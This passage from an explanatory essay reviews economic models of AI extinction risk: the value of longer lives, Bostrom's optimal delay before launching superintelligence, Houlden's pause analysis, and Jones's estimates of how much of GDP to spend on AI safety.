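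Scott and colleagues calculate how much people would pay for each successive year of added life. The table shows their results for a 40-year-old, first if health declines with age as it does now, then if ageing slows.

| Added year of life expectancy | Health declines as now | Ageing slows |
|---|---|---|
| First | $199,000 | $334,000 |
| Tenth | $149,000 | $286,000 |
| Twentieth | $106,000 | $236,000 |
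| Thirtieth | $74,000 | $190,000 |

The value falls by 63% in the first column and 43% in the second. The later gains are worth less because they are further away, and in the first column also because people would spend them in worse health. Lifespan curvature isn't the cause, because their model adds up well-being year by year, as Jones's does. When ageing slows, better health and longer life each make the other more valuable, so the value falls less.

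Scott and colleagues nevertheless describe a "virtuous circle", in which success against ageing makes further success more valuable to society. They estimate that a first slowdown in ageing that added ten years of life would be worth $367 trillion to Americans, and that a second one in 2050 would be worth $370 trillion. Individuals would pay less for the second slowdown, which lowers its value by $8.8 trillion, but the first would leave more old people alive to benefit, which adds back almost exactly the same amount. The circle therefore comes mainly from having more people, so, like Jones's 29%, it depends on how a larger population is valued.

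Ashwin and colleagues also find that curing one disease of old age increases the health gained from curing the next. But they measure the total health of everyone alive, counting a healthy year the same whether it is a person's 30th or 130th, so their result can't show whether people would value the added years equally.

The health of the added years can matter as much as curvature. In the ratings that Hall and Jones used, a year at the health of a typical 65-year-old counts as 0.73 of a year in perfect health. If AI added 40 years of that quality to 40 years in perfect health, the cutoff would be 42% instead of 50% even with σ = 0, which is close to the effect of σ = 0.26. To cancel out σ = 0.26 when life doubles in length, each year would need to be about 20% better. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption would improve a year by only 17%, so much of the improvement would need to come from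 better health.

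## What the risk cutoff means when waiting and safety work are possible

Every cutoff so far, from Jones's 29% to Bostrom's 97%, compares using AI now with never using it. If the risk is below the cutoff, using AI now is better than never using it, but making it safer first may be better still. A heart patient who would accept a 20% risk of dying in surgery rather than go without the operation might still wait if a better surgeon were arriving next month.

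### A 20% risk now or a 5% risk in ten years

Suppose AI carries a 20% risk of extinction today, and ten years of safety work would cut this to 5%. As in Bostrom's model, people have 40 years left on average and a constant 2.5% yearly death rate, so 22% of them die during the wait and 78% live to see AI. If those who survive AI's arrival live L more years on average, life expectancy is 0.8 × L with AI now and 8.8 + 0.78 × 0.95 × L with AI in ten years, where 8.8 is the average number of years people live during the wait.

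| Years left after successful AI (L) | Never use AI | Use it now at 20% risk | Use it in ten years at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 40 | 38 | 44 |
| 60 | 40 | 48 | 53 |
| 80 | 40 | 64 | 68 |
| 1,400 | 40 | 1,120 | 1,045 |

If AI adds 20 or 40 years of life, a 20% risk is below the now-or-never cutoff, but waiting is still better. If it adds only eight years, a 20% risk is too high to accept now, but a 5% risk in ten years is worth taking. A very large gain in lifespan raises the acceptable risk and also increases the loss to people who die during the wait, so using AI immediately is best only if it would give people more than about 147 years.

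### How long Bostrom's model recommends waiting

Bostrom lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year and looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the longest expected life. Let m₀ be the death rate before AI, m₁ the death rate after it, ρ the rate of time preference and λ the rate at which the risk falls. Society should then launch once the risk is no higher than

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + λ).

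If waiting brings no safety gains, λ is zero and the formula gives the now-or-never cutoff, which is 97% in Bostrom's case without discounting and 25% for Jones's halved mortality when γ is high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, λ is about 0.105, and the cutoff drops to 19% in Bostrom's case and 4% in Jones's. At Bostrom's 19%, waiting another year would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year who would have survived an immediate launch.

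The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times without discounting, along with the threshold from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch threshold | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
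| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small. Waiting achieves little when safety improves very slowly, so waits are also short in that case unless the initial risk is very high. Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but enough to be useful.

Discounting makes distant years less valuable, which usually lengthens the best wait. At a 3% discount rate, the 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If AI also makes each year of life twice as good, people have more reason to hurry, and launching immediately is best in both cases.

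A constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm of waiting. It gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. At that rate, the launch threshold for a risk that falls by 10% a year is about 6% rather than 19%, and the 8-month wait becomes roughly ten years. In the earlier example, about 8% of people, rather than 22%, would die during the ten-year wait, and waiting would be better even if successful AI gave people 1,400 years.

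The best wait also depends on age. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a launch threshold of 48% for someone with 10 years left and 13% for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose and less time to wait.

### Why the recommended pause is often short

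In more detailed versions of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, a system capable of superintelligence exists today. Its risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. With a 3% discount rate, some diminishing returns to a longer life and a better quality of life after AI, the best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Each pause ends just as progress slows, so its length depends on how long Bostrom assumes each stage lasts. He gives reasons to expect an early burst of progress, but no measurements of its size.

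In several scenarios the best plan is to develop the system faster and then pause before using it widely, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause can end early if the system keeps passing safety tests, but has to continue if it keeps failing them.

If medicine improved before superintelligence arrived, people would lose less by waiting. If death rates had already fallen to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause at a 50% initial risk would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years at a discount rate of 1.5%. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on superintelligence being the only way to get longer lives.

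Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could increase the danger. Research might move to less careful developers or secret military programmes. Computers might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends. The model's waiting times assume that safety work continues and that everyone observes the pause.

### Pausing when the benefit is growth

In 2024, Tom Houlden extended Jones's simplest model, in which society runs the AI for some years and then stops, by adding ordinary growth of 2% a year while the AI is off. With near-log utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, this change shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15. In some other cases, it is best never to start the AI.

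Jones's central case at γ = 2 helps explain why. Welfare without AI is 325 units, 25 below its ceiling, so a 1% risk of extinction lowers expected welfare by about 3.25 units. One year of AI makes consumption about 8% higher than ordinary growth would, which closes about 8% of the gap to the ceiling and raises welfare by only 2 units.

Houlden then considers pausing before using an AI that would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. He finds that a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9% raises welfare only if curvature is low and either the risk falls to 0.9% or the discount rate is low. The gain is up to 3.3% of the discounted value of the future, while some of the losses are around 0.4%.

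When the planner could choose any length of pause, Houlden's original results again recommended one only in favourable cases. In August 2025 he announced an error in the code, which had picked choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses missing from the original table. In a new calculation with γ = 2, a 2% discount rate and a yearly risk that falls by 10% for each year of waiting, the best pause lasts about 14 years and raises welfare by about 1%. Even a six-month pause brings a tiny gain on these assumptions, so Houlden's results for short pauses may also be too pessimistic.

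### How much to spend on safety

Society can also pay to reduce the risk. In his 2025 paper on prevention, Jones assumes that AI will go ahead and asks how much of its income a society should spend on making it safer. The planner divides income between consumption c and safety spending x. Extinction comes at the end of a period of T years with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The planner maximises

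u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·βV,

where V is the well-being people can expect after that period and β discounts it. At the best level of spending, another dollar of consumption and another dollar of safety add the same amount of well-being. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

s/(1−s) = η · δ · βV/(u′(c)·c).

Here η is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, δ is the risk that remains, and the last term is the value of people's remaining lives in years of consumption. Jones uses values he considers low for all three and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

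The full calculation lets all three change with spending. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years and γ is 2. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would cut it from 1% to 0.75%. The planner then spends 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. In Jones's central case, a planner with the same γ would accept a 29% risk of extinction rather than go without AI. It can therefore be worth spending almost a sixth of GDP a year to reduce a risk that is far below the cutoff.

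| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
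| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The value of life matters much more here than it did for the cutoff with halved mortality, because people give up consumption to pay for safety. The more they value their lives, the more they should spend on it.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with initial risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of assumptions about how well safety spending works. With no weight on future generations, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar brings about $3 of benefit in the baseline, so safety work a fifth as effective would not be worth paying for.

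Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety work reduces the risk of extinction, so the 8.1% average partly reflects the ranges Jones chose. He told Gilson that he couldn't say what the right number was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In his August 2025 slides, he claims more modestly that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. This claim is more convincing because it can hold even if safety work is much less effective on a large scale. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, even without assuming that distant generations matter enormously.

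The cost of safety can include lost output as well as research budgets. Jones mainly compares it with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount. Slowing AI down would also mean losing output, and his slides list it as a possible strategy, along with focusing on narrower AI for uses such as medical research.

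In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest much more but doubts that governments will. She compares the problem to asteroid defence, estimating that about $3 billion of American spending cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected deaths avoided, at roughly $750,000 each. Jones's figure for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million per life. Public indifference doesn't seem to explain the low spending, since 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority.

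Chevalier suggests that voters may struggle to judge very small risks, and that countries can rely on others to pay. Both problems could be worse for AI, because experts disagree about the danger and countries that take fewer precautions may gain economically. AI companies have a similar incentive to keep racing, since a company that slows down alone is worse off but may do little to reduce the danger. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.
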